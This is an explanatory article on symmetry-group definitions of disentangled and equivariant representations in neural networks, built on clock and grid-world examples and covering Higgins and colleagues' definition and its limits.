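# Symmetry-group definitions of disentangled and equivariant representations in learned models

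## Groups, actions and equivariant maps

A neural network converts its input, such as a photograph, a word or a sum, into a long list of numbers that its later layers work from. This list is the network's internal representation of the input, and the space in which all such lists lie is the latent space. Research on disentangled and equivariant representations studies how the representation changes when something in the world changes, such as when an object slides to the left, a lamp dims or an hour passes. The same change in the world may not always produce the same change in the representation. For example, a network can represent every hour of the day differently, yet its representation can move in one direction from noon to one o'clock and in an unrelated direction from four to five.

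Language models arrange the calendar months in a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this circle to a regularity in text, where the frequency with which two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The circle suggests that "one month later" might be a rotation by a fixed angle. Making this precise takes a little algebra, nearly all of which can be illustrated with the twelve hours of a clock.

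### Groups and actions

A set of transformations is a group if any two done in succession amount to another in the set, each can be undone by one in the set, and the set includes doing nothing. For example, the hour hand of a clock can be moved forward by 0 to 11 hours. Moving it five hours and then nine is the same as moving it two, since 14 wraps round to 2, and moving it seven more hours undoes a move of five. These twelve transformations form the cyclic group of order 12, written Z₁₂ or C₁₂. The textbook definition of a group also requires associativity, meaning that when three elements are combined in a given order, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair is combined first, but transformations satisfy this automatically. The elements of Z₁₂ also commute, meaning that the order of the moves doesn't matter, so five hours and then nine is the same as nine and then five. Many groups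 lack this property, including the rotations of a book in three dimensions, where a quarter turn about one axis and then another leaves the book facing a different way than the same turns in the opposite order.

A group action is a rule by which each element of a group moves the points of some set, subject to two conditions: doing nothing leaves every point where it is, and composing two elements composes their moves. On a clock, the group elements are shifts and the points are the hours, so "add one hour" moves 3 to 4. The shifts and the hours are easy to confuse because exactly one shift takes twelve o'clock to any given hour, so each hour can also name a shift. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, use this correspondence to treat the twelve months as the elements of the same group, after choosing a month to count from.

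*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a book-length survey of symmetry in network design, points out that the definition of a group specifies how its elements compose but not what they are. This is why different things, such as months and hours, often share a group. Comparing groups therefore means comparing how their elements compose, which is done with homomorphisms. A homomorphism is a map between groups that preserves composition, meaning that the image of a product is the product of the images. For example, recording only whether a shift is odd or even gives a homomorphism from the clock's group to a group with two elements. Two odd shifts, for instance, always combine into an even one. Recording whether a shift is longer than five hours does not give a homomorphism. Shifts of 1 and 2 hours are both short and combine into a short shift, but shifts of 3 and 4 hours are both short and combine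 into a long one, so there is no consistent way to define the product of "short" and "short".

Two 12-hour clocks side by side have 144 transformations, each a pair of hour shifts, one for each clock. These form a direct product, a group built from two factors that commute and act independently, so moving one clock leaves the other alone. A single clock's group is also a direct product, because 12 is 3 × 4 and 3 and 4 have no common factor. Every shift is, in exactly one way, a shift by 0, 4 or 8 hours combined with a shift by 0, 3, 6 or 9 hours. For instance, shifting by 4 hours and then by 9 is the same as shifting by one. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) bases its definition of disentanglement on direct products. It suggests that cyclic groups of any non-prime size may split in this way, but its example, the cyclic group of size 4, does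 not. In a product of two two-element groups, applying any element twice changes nothing, whereas two one-hour shifts on a four-hour clock move it by two hours.

### Equivariant and invariant maps

Let f be an encoder, a map that sends each state w of the world to a point f(w) in the latent space, and suppose that a group acts both on the world and on the latent space. The encoder is equivariant if

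f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every transformation g and every state w.

On the left, g changes the world, and then the encoder encodes the new state. On the right, the encoder encodes the old state, and then g transforms the code. One can draw this as a square with the old state, the new state, the old code and the new code at its corners. Equivariance means that both routes from the old state to the new code give the same result, in which case mathematicians say that the square commutes.

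For the clock, place hour x at

f(x) = exp(2πix/12).

Here exp(iθ) is the point at angle θ on the circle of radius 1 in the plane of complex numbers, and multiplying two such points adds their angles. Hour x therefore sits at an angle of 30x degrees. Now add an hour:

f(x + 1) = exp(2πi(x + 1)/12) = exp(2πi/12) · f(x).

The factor exp(2πi/12), about 0.866 + 0.5i, does not depend on x, so adding one hour always multiplies the code by the same number, which rotates it by 30 degrees. At three o'clock the code is i. Advancing the clock to four and then encoding gives −0.5 + 0.866i, and so does multiplying i by the factor. At eleven o'clock the extra 30 degrees complete the circle and give the code for twelve, so the two results agree there too. A network stores real numbers, so in practice the code is the pair (cos 30x°, sin 30x°), and the multiplication is a 2×2 rotation matrix with rows (cos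 30°, −sin 30°) and (sin 30°, cos 30°). Applying that matrix twelve times gives the identity, just as adding twelve hours returns the clock to its starting hour.

An encoder might map each hour x on a 12-hour clock, from 0 to 11, to the number x on a line. Adding an hour then adds 1 to the code, except at 11, where it subtracts 11. This is still a rule for how the codes change, though a less simple one. Such a rule always exists when the encoder is one-to-one, meaning that different states get different codes. Higgins and colleagues construct it by decoding, changing the state and encoding again: g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)). Equivariance alone is therefore a weak constraint on a one-to-one encoder. The substantive constraints come from further requirements on the action on the latent space, for example that each group element act as a matrix.

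An encoder that maps different states to the same code may not be equivariant. For example, if it records only whether the hour is before six, hours 0 and 5 share a code, but an hour later they become 1 and 6, which have different codes. No function of the code alone can therefore determine the code an hour later. This is a practical concern because neural networks are not guaranteed in general to be one-to-one, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) notes, and an object hidden behind another can make two different states look identical. However, an encoder that records only whether the hour is odd or even also merges states and is still equivariant, because adding an hour always swaps the two codes.

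At the extreme an encoder can ignore the transformation altogether. A map is invariant if f(g·w) = f(w), which is equivariance with a group action on the latent space that moves nothing. Image classifiers commonly combine the two. In the convolutional networks that *Geometric Deep Learning* describes, a shift of the picture shifts the output of each convolutional layer by the same amount, and a final pooling step discards the position, so that a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner get the same label. The invariant output no longer contains where the cat was. The equivariant layers before it do. (Older signal-processing texts say "shift-invariant" for what is strictly shift-equivariance, which causes some confusion.)

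### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning a representation is usually the internal representation defined above, a vector of activations. In algebra the word means something else. A group representation is a homomorphism ρ from a group to invertible matrices, so that

ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h).

An internal representation is a point in a space, whereas a group representation assigns to each transformation a linear map of the whole space. Equivalently, a group representation is a group action in which every element acts as a matrix. The two are especially easy to confuse in the clock example, because the internal representation of three o'clock is the number i, and the group representation sends "add three hours" to multiplication by i. They match because twelve o'clock was placed at 1. Placing it at −1 instead changes all twelve internal representations but none of the multipliers.

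Some group representations break into smaller ones. If every matrix maps some smaller subspace, other than the zero point, into itself, one can study the action on that subspace separately. A group representation with no such subspace is irreducible. Every group representation of a finite group splits into irreducible ones, and Higgins and colleagues recall that the pieces are the same however it is split, apart from their order and the choice of coordinates. In suitable coordinates, each matrix then consists of blocks along the diagonal, one per piece.

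### The frequencies of the clock

For a group whose elements commute, every irreducible representation over the complex numbers has dimension one: each group element becomes multiplication by a single number. That makes it possible to find all of them for the clock in a few lines. Let z be the number that stands for "add one hour". Adding a hours must then be zᵃ. Adding twelve hours is doing nothing, so z¹² = 1, and exactly twelve complex numbers satisfy that equation. They are exp(2πik/12) for k = 0, 1, …, 11, which gives the twelve irreducible representations

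ρₖ(add a hours) = exp(2πika/12).

These are called the characters of the cyclic group, and are also the waves of ordinary Fourier analysis on twelve points, with *k* as the frequency. At frequency *k*, a shift of *a* hours becomes a rotation by 30*ka* degrees.

| Frequency k | Turn for each added hour | Distinct points on the circle | Hours that share a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | all of them |
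| 1 | 30° | 12 | none |
| 2 | 60° | 6 | hours 6 apart |
| 3 | 90° | 4 | hours 4 apart |
| 4 | 120° | 3 | hours 3 apart |
| 5 | 150° | 12 | none |
| 6 | 180° | 2 | hours 2 apart |

Frequencies 7 to 11 repeat frequencies 5 to 1 with the rotation in the opposite direction. Over the real numbers, the two frequencies in each pair, such as 7 and 5, share one plane with a cosine and a sine as its coordinates. That plane is irreducible because a rotation strictly between 0 and 180 degrees maps no line to itself. Frequency 0 is the invariant case.

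Any quantity that depends on the hour, such as the number of trains leaving a station, is a weighted sum of the twelve characters. Moving the whole timetable an hour later rotates each weight by a fixed angle that depends on its character, without changing the weight's size. Interpretability papers that report "Fourier features" in a network and papers that report "irreducible representations" may therefore have found the same object. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round as hours do.

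Real text produces a rough version of the same pattern. Storan and colleagues find the months on two circles in word embeddings (vectors that represent words) based on a Wikipedia corpus of 17 million tokens. The median step per month is 31 degrees on one circle and 66 on the other, while exact symmetry would give 30 (frequency 1) and 60 (frequency 2). Frequency 5 puts five and seven o'clock next to twelve. With the twelve notes of the scale in place of the hours, this order is the circle of fifths, which Storan and colleagues recover from the chord sequences of Bach's chorales.

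Numbers commute under multiplication, so a one-dimensional group representation sends gh and hg to the same number and loses any difference between them. Matrices need not commute, so a representation that uses them can preserve the difference. As a small example, He and colleagues write out the group of six ways to reorder three things. It has two one-dimensional irreducible representations and one made of 2×2 matrices. In the 2×2 representation, the matrices for cycling the three things and for swapping two of them give different products depending on the order of multiplication. For every finite group, the squares of the irreducible representations' dimensions add up to the number of elements. Here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the clock has twelve one-dimensional representations, whose squares add up to 12.

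### Composition and distance

A latent space can agree with the world in two ways that are easily confused. Algebraic correspondence is agreement in how transformations compose, while geometric similarity is agreement in the distances or angles between encoded points, which similarity matrices and the scores built on them compare. The clock codes at frequencies 1 and 5 have the same algebra, since in both "add one hour" is a fixed rotation that first returns to its start after twelve steps, but noon is next to one o'clock in the first code and next to five o'clock in the second. Stretching a circle into an ellipse also changes the distances but not how shifts compose. If the stretch is the matrix A, each rotation R becomes ARA⁻¹, and these matrices multiply just as the rotations did. The arrangement of points also doesn't determine how a network uses them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht,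 Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that represents the months in a circle, and found that it computes "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in any other sum, and converting 14 to February in later layers, rather than by rotating the circle.

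## The definition of a disentangled representation by symmetry groups

A photograph of an animal depends on several things, such as the animal's size, its ear length and whether it has feet or fins. Machine-learning researchers call these factors of variation. An internal representation is disentangled, roughly, if it keeps the factors apart, so that one can read or change the size without affecting the ear length. By 2018 researchers had many methods for training networks to do this and several scores for measuring their success, but they had not agreed on what a factor was. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), who give the animal example, remarked in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* that most authors avoided explicit definitions and that others held conflicting notions.

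They sorted the existing notions by three properties. A representation is modular if each of its dimensions (each number in the list) carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor occupies only one or a few dimensions, and explicit if a simple map, such as a linear one, recovers each factor's value. Different scores tested for different combinations of these properties, and researchers disagreed about which score tested for which. According to Ridgeway and Mozer, the score published with β-VAE, a training method from 2017, includes modularity but not compactness, while Higgins and colleagues list the same score among those that assume compactness.

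The scores also disagree about which networks are better. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), which covers more than 14,000 trained models on eight data sets, reports that the scores do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. In *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022), the ranking of methods often changed from score to score once the comparison included a model with high-dimensional codes. A theoretical analysis, *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), concludes that existing scores do not reliably rate disentangled codes high and entangled ones low. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial codes of known quality and found that every score failed in at least one common setting, including one popular score that stayed perfect after the code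 had lost nine of its ten factors.

Higgins and colleagues proposed starting from transformations instead of factors. Pushing a cup across a table changes its position but not its colour, while painting it changes only its colour. They argued that such selective changes give data a structure worth learning. They took the idea from physics, where the study of symmetries has led to conservation laws and predictions of new particles.

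### Forerunners

In a 1979 book that Higgins and colleagues quote, the psychologist J. J. Gibson listed what stays the same in vision under changes such as those in illumination and viewpoint. Much of the later work on object recognition treated these changes as a nuisance to discard. Higgins and colleagues object that a general-purpose representation has to serve tasks that nobody has specified yet, so nobody knows which changes are nuisances. They therefore prefer equivariant codes, which retain the changes.

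*Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups* (Cohen and Welling, 2014) is the closest precedent. Cohen and Welling observed that when rotating a picture mixes all its pixel values, it makes no sense to treat the pixels as separate quantities. A change of coordinates may reveal subspaces that the rotations never mix with one another, and those are the real components. Dividing the space into the smallest such subspaces gives the irreducible representations of the group, which they defined as the disentangled parts. To test this, they trained a model on 250,000 pairs of small patches of random noise, where the second patch in each pair was a rotated copy of the first. The model learned coordinates in which rotating the patch rotates many separate planes, each at its own whole-number frequency, and it estimated nearly all the frequencies correctly. For shifts along a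 line of pixels, the same construction gives the ordinary Fourier transform.

That model handles only commutative groups. In a companion paper, *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (2014), Cohen and Welling extended the approach to rotations in three dimensions and explained why the matrices have to form a group representation. If the matrices don't preserve composition, applying the matrix for a half-turn twice might not return the original vector, even though two half-turns about the same axis return an object to its original orientation.

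Cohen and Welling count every irreducible block as a separate component, even when a single rotation acts on all of them. Higgins and colleagues instead group the blocks by which transformation acts on them. This requires the symmetry group to be a direct product of subgroups.

### World states, observations and codes

Their running example is a grid world in which a single object can move left, right, up or down on an N × N grid and change colour in N steps around a circular scale of hues. An object that leaves the grid at one edge reappears at the opposite edge. A state is a triple (x, y, c) of column, row and colour, so there are N³ states. The transformations form the direct product G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c of three cyclic groups, one each for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

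A network never receives the triple itself. Let W be the set of world states, O the set of observations and Z the latent space. A process b turns each state into an observation, for example by drawing a picture, and the network h turns the observation into a code:

W → O → Z, with f = h ∘ b.

The composite f combines the encoder from the previous section with the step that draws the picture. The definition's conditions apply to f because pictures do not always contain enough information for a group to act on them. As Cohen and Welling point out, turning a solid object can bring into view surfaces that the old picture did not show, so no rule that uses the old picture alone can produce the new one. If every state has its own picture, the action carries over to pictures by the rule g·o = b(g·b⁻¹(o)). Pérez Rey, Tonnaer and colleagues (2020) make this assumption in *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based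 Disentanglement* and work with pictures directly.

Suppose that G = G₁ × … × Gₙ acts on W. Higgins and colleagues call the internal representation disentangled with respect to this decomposition if:

1. G also acts on the latent space Z.
2. f is equivariant, so f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every g in G and w in W.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that each factor Gᵢ changes only its own part Zᵢ and leaves the other parts fixed.

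With two factors, the action on a code (z₁, z₂) has the form

(g₁, g₂)·(z₁, z₂) = (g₁·z₁, g₂·z₂).

The new value of the first part depends only on g₁ and z₁. In the grid world, a step to the right can change only the column part of the code, whatever the object's row or colour. An internal representation that meets the three conditions is symmetry-based disentangled. This definition replaces the factors of variation with the factors of the group, so whether something counts as a factor depends on which transformations commute and act independently.

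The conditions allow a part to have any number of dimensions and any coordinates. For example, the colour part could be a single hue or three numbers for red, green and blue. The moves within a part also need not follow any simple formula.

### The linear version

If every group element also acts on Z as a matrix, the internal representation is linear symmetry-based disentangled. The action is then a group representation ρ, and it takes the form

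ρ(g₁, …, gₙ) = ρ₁(g₁) ⊕ … ⊕ ρₙ(gₙ),

where ⊕ means that the matrices sit as blocks along the diagonal, with zeros everywhere else. Higgins and colleagues expect an agent with such a code to learn the effects of its actions much more efficiently than one whose codes move in non-linear ways.

For the grid world they give each kind of change its own circle:

f(x, y, c) = (exp(2πix/N), exp(2πiy/N), exp(2πic/N)).

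These are three complex numbers, or six real ones. With N = 12, each circle is the clock code from the previous section, and the six numbers are the cosines and sines of 30x°, 30y° and 30c°. If R(θ) is the 2×2 matrix that rotates the plane by θ, then moving a columns and b rows and advancing the colour by d steps acts as

ρ(a, b, d) = R(30a°) ⊕ R(30b°) ⊕ R(30d°).

We can check equivariance at the edge of the grid, where the wrap-around could break it. An object in column 11 and row 2 with colour 5 has the code (0.866, −0.5, 0.5, 0.866, −0.866, 0.5). A step to the right applies R(30°) to the first pair and leaves the other four numbers unchanged. The first pair becomes (0.75 + 0.25, 0.433 − 0.433), which is (1, 0). In the world, the same step moves the object to column 0, whose code begins with (cos 0°, sin 0°), also (1, 0). The same check works for the other states, as it did for the hours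 of the clock.

Suppose that a network keeps the column circle but replaces the colour circle with exp(2πi(c − x)/12), which records the difference between colour and column. No information is lost, since adding the column to the difference gives the colour back. The code is still equivariant, and every transformation still acts as a matrix. However, the new circle turns by 30 degrees when the colour advances and by −30 degrees when the object steps to the right, so two factors act on one block, which the linear version of the definition forbids.

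Over the complex numbers, every irreducible representation of G₁ × G₂ is a tensor product ρ₁ ⊗ ρ₂ of one irreducible representation from each factor. To form its matrix, one replaces each entry of ρ₁(g₁) with that entry times the matrix ρ₂(g₂). A factor acts trivially on this block if its matrices are all the identity. The linear version permits a block only if at most one factor acts on it non-trivially. An irreducible block has no smaller nonzero invariant subspaces, so if two factors both act on it non-trivially, no change of coordinates can split it into a separate part for each. The 12-step grid world has 1,728 irreducible representations, one for each choice of three frequencies. The linear version permits the 34 in which at least two frequencies are zero.

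A permitted code also remains permitted after a change of coordinates. Pérez Rey and colleagues measure a code's error by undoing each transformation in the latent space and measuring how far the resulting points scatter. If the code is exactly equivariant, the points coincide. A code consisting of two perfect circles, written as four numbers, had an error of virtually zero both before and after a random linear map mixed the four numbers.

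### What a trained network learned

The three circles are a construction on paper. Higgins and colleagues also trained a network called CCI-VAE on pictures of such a world, with shades of grey as the colours. CCI-VAE is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each picture into a few noisy numbers and to rebuild the picture from them. It was among the best disentangling methods of the time, and its training involved no group. The codes that it learned were approximately

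f(x, y, c) ≈ (λₓx, λ_y y, λ_c c),

with a fixed scale λ for each coordinate. A step to the right therefore shifts one number by λₓ and leaves the others almost unchanged. Shifts in different directions commute, as the moves do. Twelve steps to the right, though, should bring the object back to where it began, and twelve shifts move the code by 12λₓ. The codes lie along straight lines and have lost the wrap-around.

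These shifts are not linear either, since a matrix keeps zero in place and a shift moves it. No matrix can cycle through twelve codes on a line, because a matrix acting on a single real number multiplies it by a constant, and only 1 and −1 return every number to its starting value after repeated multiplication. A linear action therefore needs at least two dimensions to cycle through more than two points.

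Higgins and colleagues describe the result as an acceptable approximation to the group action, based on plots of the codes and of pictures rebuilt from them. How close it is depends partly on which action is meant. If the codes followed the formula exactly, they would meet all three conditions under an action that shifts each code by λₓ, except at the last column, where it moves the code back to the first, as with the hours on a number line in the previous section. They would still fail the linear version. In *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) measured a range of common methods based on variational autoencoders and found that most do not learn linear symmetry-based disentangled codes.

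### Rotations in three dimensions

The orientation of a solid object does not split into three factors, one for turning about each axis. The rotations about any one axis do form a group, any two of these groups share only the rotation by zero, and together the three generate all rotations. But elements from different factors of a direct product always commute, and rotations about different axes generally do not, as with the quarter turns of the book in the previous section.

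Higgins and colleagues add, without proof, that the group of three-dimensional rotations, SO(3), cannot be split into a direct product of two nontrivial subgroups in any way. To prove this, suppose that SO(3) were such a product, A × B, and that A contained a rotation by some nonzero angle θ. In a direct product, turning the whole frame of reference carries elements of A to elements of A, so A would contain the rotation by θ about every axis. Each rotation in B would have to commute with all of these. But two nontrivial rotations commute only if they share an axis or are both half-turns about perpendicular axes, and no rotation can meet either condition for every axis, so B would have to be trivial.

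A representation that is disentangled in this sense must therefore keep all of an object's orientation in one part. In the linear version, the smallest non-trivial block for SO(3) is the 3×3 rotation matrix, and Cohen and Welling built their model of rotating objects from these blocks and larger ones of dimension 5, 7 and up. Orientation as a whole can still separate from colour, because SO(3) × G_c is a direct product. A test that lists three rotation angles as three factors requires a separation that the definition rules out.

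### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Higgins and colleagues use the definition to address the old disputes one by one. Everyone had wanted modularity, and they say their definition also requires it, with group factors in place of factors of variation. However, the definition assigns each subspace, but not necessarily each dimension, to one factor. The scrambled circles that Pérez Rey and colleagues tested therefore satisfy it, even though random mixing generally makes each of the four numbers depend on both angles. They would get a lower score on a measure computed one dimension at a time, such as Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score.

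The definition allows a factor to occupy several dimensions. Ridgeway and Mozer had argued for this using the example of an object's orientation in a picture. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) places 359 degrees next to 0 degrees, but it uses two dimensions for one factor, so the angle alone would score higher on compactness. The linear version of the definition requires more than one real dimension for any factor that wraps around and has more than two positions, because multiplying a single real number by a constant cannot cycle it through more than two values.

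Explicitness requires that the code hold every factor and that a linear map recover the factors' values. Higgins and colleagues keep the first requirement, but only relative to a decomposition of the symmetry group, and they keep the second only in the linear version of their definition. For example, a code may have one part for position and one for colour, with rows and columns mixed in the position part. This code is disentangled with respect to Gₚ × G_c, where Gₚ contains all changes of position, but entangled with respect to Gₓ × G_y × G_c.

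That exception confuses two kinds of linearity. In the linear version, the transformations act as matrices, whereas explicitness concerns recovering a value from the code. The straight-line codes of CCI-VAE give the column number by a linear map, but no matrix transforms them correctly. Matrices do transform the circular codes correctly, but the column number is not a linear function of a cosine and a sine. Ridgeway and Mozer's own test of explicitness favours the circle because it uses a linear classifier to separate each value from all the others. A linear boundary can separate any one point on a circle from the rest, but not a point in the middle of a line.

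Researchers still disagree about what a factor is, despite the symmetry-group definition. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) describes one tradition that treats factors as statistically independent quantities and another that treats them as nodes in a causal graph. It proposes instead that changing one factor should alter the observation in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also defines disentanglement without groups. It calls a code disentangled if each part depends only on its own share of the underlying factors, and if varying that part changes the decoded observation exactly as varying those factors would. This resembles the splitting of Z, but the factors are a given list of quantities, and the definition does not specify how changes compose.

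### The choice of decomposition

The symmetry-based definition takes the decomposition of the group as given. In the grid world, we can replace the step to the right with a combined move that goes one column to the right and advances the colour by one. Combined moves commute with colour steps, the two kinds have only "do nothing" in common, and together they produce every change of column and colour. They therefore form a direct product that is algebraically as good as the original. A combined move leaves colour minus column (c − x) unchanged, and a colour step leaves the column (x) unchanged. With respect to this decomposition, the code that stored c − x is disentangled and the three-circle code is entangled.

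Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed decompositions exist and call them unnatural. They assume that the structure of the world dictates a natural decomposition and that it is already known, and they leave finding it to future work. They suggest that an agent could discover it by acting, for instance by noticing that gravity makes vertical movements different from horizontal ones. They connect this with a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), showing that learning disentangled codes from unlabelled data is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data.

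Later methods that adopt the definition often use a decomposition specified by hand. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025), which takes its notion of disentanglement from Higgins and colleagues, specifies which coordinates of the code each action should not change, and penalises any predicted change in them. The training method of Tonnaer and colleagues needs both the group and its decomposition in advance. They call this "a relatively strong assumption", though expert knowledge can often satisfy it, for example when a factor is known to be a rotation.

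## What the definition leaves undetermined

If an encoder is one-to-one, the symmetry group's action on world states carries over to their codes, so the encoder is equivariant. This is true even of an encoder that assigns a different random number to each of the twelve hours on a clock. Any restriction in the definition by Higgins and colleagues must therefore come from its other requirements, which are that each factor has a separate part of the latent space and, in the linear version, that the group acts on that space through matrices. These requirements exclude some codes, but fewer than one might expect.

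### Equivariance for free

Consider an object that is either a square or a circle and either red or blue. One can flip its shape, its colour, both or neither, and these four transformations form a direct product of two two-element groups. A one-hot code gives each state a coordinate of its own:

- red square: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue square: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- red circle: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- blue circle: (0, 0, 0, 1)

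Flipping the colour swaps the first number with the second and the third with the fourth. This permutes the coordinates, so it can be written as a matrix. The same holds for any group acting on any finite set of states, because each transformation permutes the states. A lookup table can therefore trivially satisfy even the requirement that the action be linear.

It does not make the code disentangled. Call the four numbers z₁ to z₄ and change to these coordinates:

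| Coordinate | Flip the shape | Flip the colour |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ | unchanged | unchanged |
| z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄ | changes sign | unchanged |
| z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄ | unchanged | changes sign |
| z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄ | changes sign | changes sign |

These are the four irreducible representations of the group, each appearing once. The last is a tensor product on which both factors act, and the linear version of the definition rules out such blocks. It equals 1 for a red square or a blue circle and −1 for the other two objects. No change of coordinates removes it, because a group representation always splits into the same irreducible pieces.

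Now replace the one-hot code with two short lists side by side, (1, 0) or (0, 1) for the shape and (1, 0) or (0, 1) for the colour. This code also has four numbers, and flips also permute them, but it is linear symmetry-based disentangled. One can tell the two codes apart by addition. If the latent space splits into a shape subspace and a colour subspace, every code is a sum u(shape) + v(colour), so

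f(red square) + f(blue circle) = f(blue square) + f(red circle).

The four codes must form a parallelogram, so the two pairs of opposite corners must have equal sums. The two lists satisfy this condition, since both sums are (1, 1, 1, 1). The one-hot code does not, since its sums are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The argument does not depend on the action being linear, so requiring separate subspaces constrains the representation even without linearity.

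But they constrain how the factors combine, not how transformations within a factor compose. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) calls a map a product function if each part of its output depends only on the corresponding part of its input. A one-to-one product function always meets the non-linear definition, because each part inherits an action from its own factor. In the 12-step grid world, for example, the column part could put the twelve columns at twelve arbitrary points on a line, in any order. The same code would meet the definition equally well if steps to the right went through the columns in some other order.

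Requiring the steps to act as matrices does not change this if the representation has enough dimensions. Three one-hot vectors of length twelve, one each for column, row and colour, satisfy the linear definition whatever the order of the steps. The choice of group starts to constrain the codes when there are few dimensions. Suppose the column code has only two numbers. The step to the right is then a 2×2 matrix that, applied repeatedly, takes the first code through twelve different points and back. Up to a change of coordinates, this matrix must be a rotation by 30 or 150 degrees in either direction, so the codes must lie on an ellipse centred at the origin, in an order that one of these rotations produces. The steps from two neighbouring columns are enough to determine the matrix, so the steps from the other ten can be used to test it. With one-hot codes, all twelve steps are needed to determine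 the matrix, which leaves none for testing.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the physical world and not its intrinsic nature. Newman argued that any collection of things can have any given structure if it has enough members and we may choose the relations among them freely. Knowing only the structure would then amount to knowing how many things there are. Similarly, if we may choose the action on the latent space freely, knowing that a one-to-one code is equivariant amounts to knowing that different states have different codes.

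A natural reply to Newman's objection is to restrict which relations count. We could count only those expressible as low-dimensional matrices, which is reasonable for neural networks because their layers consist largely of matrix multiplications. However, the algebra gives no reason to choose this restriction over others.

### Encoders that merge states

The inherited action is available only if different states have different codes. When an encoder merges states, an action exists on the codes if and only if merged states stay merged:

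if f(w₁) = f(w₂), then f(g·w₁) = f(g·w₂) for every transformation g.

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, derives this condition in a few lines. Suppose first that the codes have an action that makes f equivariant. If w₁ and w₂ share a code, then

f(g·w₁) = g·f(w₁) = g·f(w₂) = f(g·w₂).

Conversely, suppose that merged states stay merged. To transform a code z, pick any state w with f(w) = z and define g·z as f(g·w). It makes no difference which state one picks, because all the states with code z still share a code after g. Composition then comes for free:

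g·(h·z) = g·f(h·w) = f(gh·w) = (gh)·z.

So if an exact action on the codes exists, it must compose. Sun concludes that experiments on composition in a network measure how well the fitted operators approximate the action, rather than testing the group law.

The condition leaves few options for the clock. If one pair of hours four apart shares a code, shifting the pair shows that every such pair does. An equivariant encoder can therefore merge hours only at a regular spacing of 6, 4, 3, 2 or 1, and these are the mergers that the clock's frequencies produce. It cannot split the day at six o'clock, even though that would make two classes of six hours, as a spacing of 2 does.

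A constant encoder, which gives every state the same code, trivially meets all three conditions of the definition if every transformation leaves every part of the code unchanged. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) uses this example to show that the definition does not require the code to be informative, and offers two repairs. The weaker repair requires the action to be faithful, meaning that different transformations have different effects on the codes. The stronger requires that some decoder can recover the factors from the code. For example, suppose a wall clock is either black or white and is never repainted. A code that records only the hour has a faithful action, since the twelve hour shifts all affect it differently, but no decoder can recover the clock's colour from it.

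Recovering a factor and transforming it are different abilities too. In Sun's example, an input has two parts (u, v), and the encoder keeps only u. The code then gives u perfectly, but no operation on it can reproduce the effect of swapping u and v, because the new u is the discarded v. When the encoder and the transformation are both linear, a matching operation on the code exists exactly when every input with code zero still has code zero after the transformation. Adding u to v meets this condition, but adding v to u does not. Discarded information therefore matters only when the code of the transformed input depends on it. Sun found that in four pretrained vision networks, images with nearly equal outputs often no longer had nearly equal outputs after the same change of hue.

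Higgins and colleagues recognise the problem, for instance when one object hides another, and reply that an agent can look again from another position. This restores the missing information, but it also changes the encoder, which now has to take in several views instead of a single picture.

### The same group, split differently

The grid world's group can be split in ways that mix column and colour, and the group of shape and colour flips can also be split in more than one way. Besides the identity, it contains three transformations, which flip the shape, the colour or both. Each undoes itself, and any two generate the whole group as a direct product. There are therefore three decompositions, and each forbids a different coordinate from the table above. For example, if the factors are "flip the shape" and "flip both", the shape coordinate changes under both factors, so the linear version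 forbids it. The previously forbidden coordinate is now allowed because it changes under "flip the shape" but not under "flip both".

A factor may also split further. On a wheel of six hues, every change of hue can be written in exactly one way as a step of 0 or 3 hues combined with a step of 0, 2 or 4. The group of these changes, C₆, is therefore C₂ × C₃. This split exists because 2 and 3 are coprime. Higgins and colleagues use C₄ as their example, which has no such split, but their point would hold for C₆.

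Under the linear definition, splitting a group more finely can do harm, despite the argument that a later task can pick out the parts it needs. The usual code for six hues places hue c at exp(2πic/6) on a circle. A step of three hues is a half-turn and a step of two is a turn of 120 degrees. These steps generate the factors of C₂ × C₃, and both factors act on the same plane, so the code is entangled. The disentangled alternative combines a sign, (−1)ᶜ, with a point on a triangle, exp(2πic/3), and places neighbouring hues further apart than opposite ones. With seven hues the group does not split, so the circular code is not entangled. It would be odd if the quality of a colour code depended on whether someone had divided the wheel into six steps or seven.

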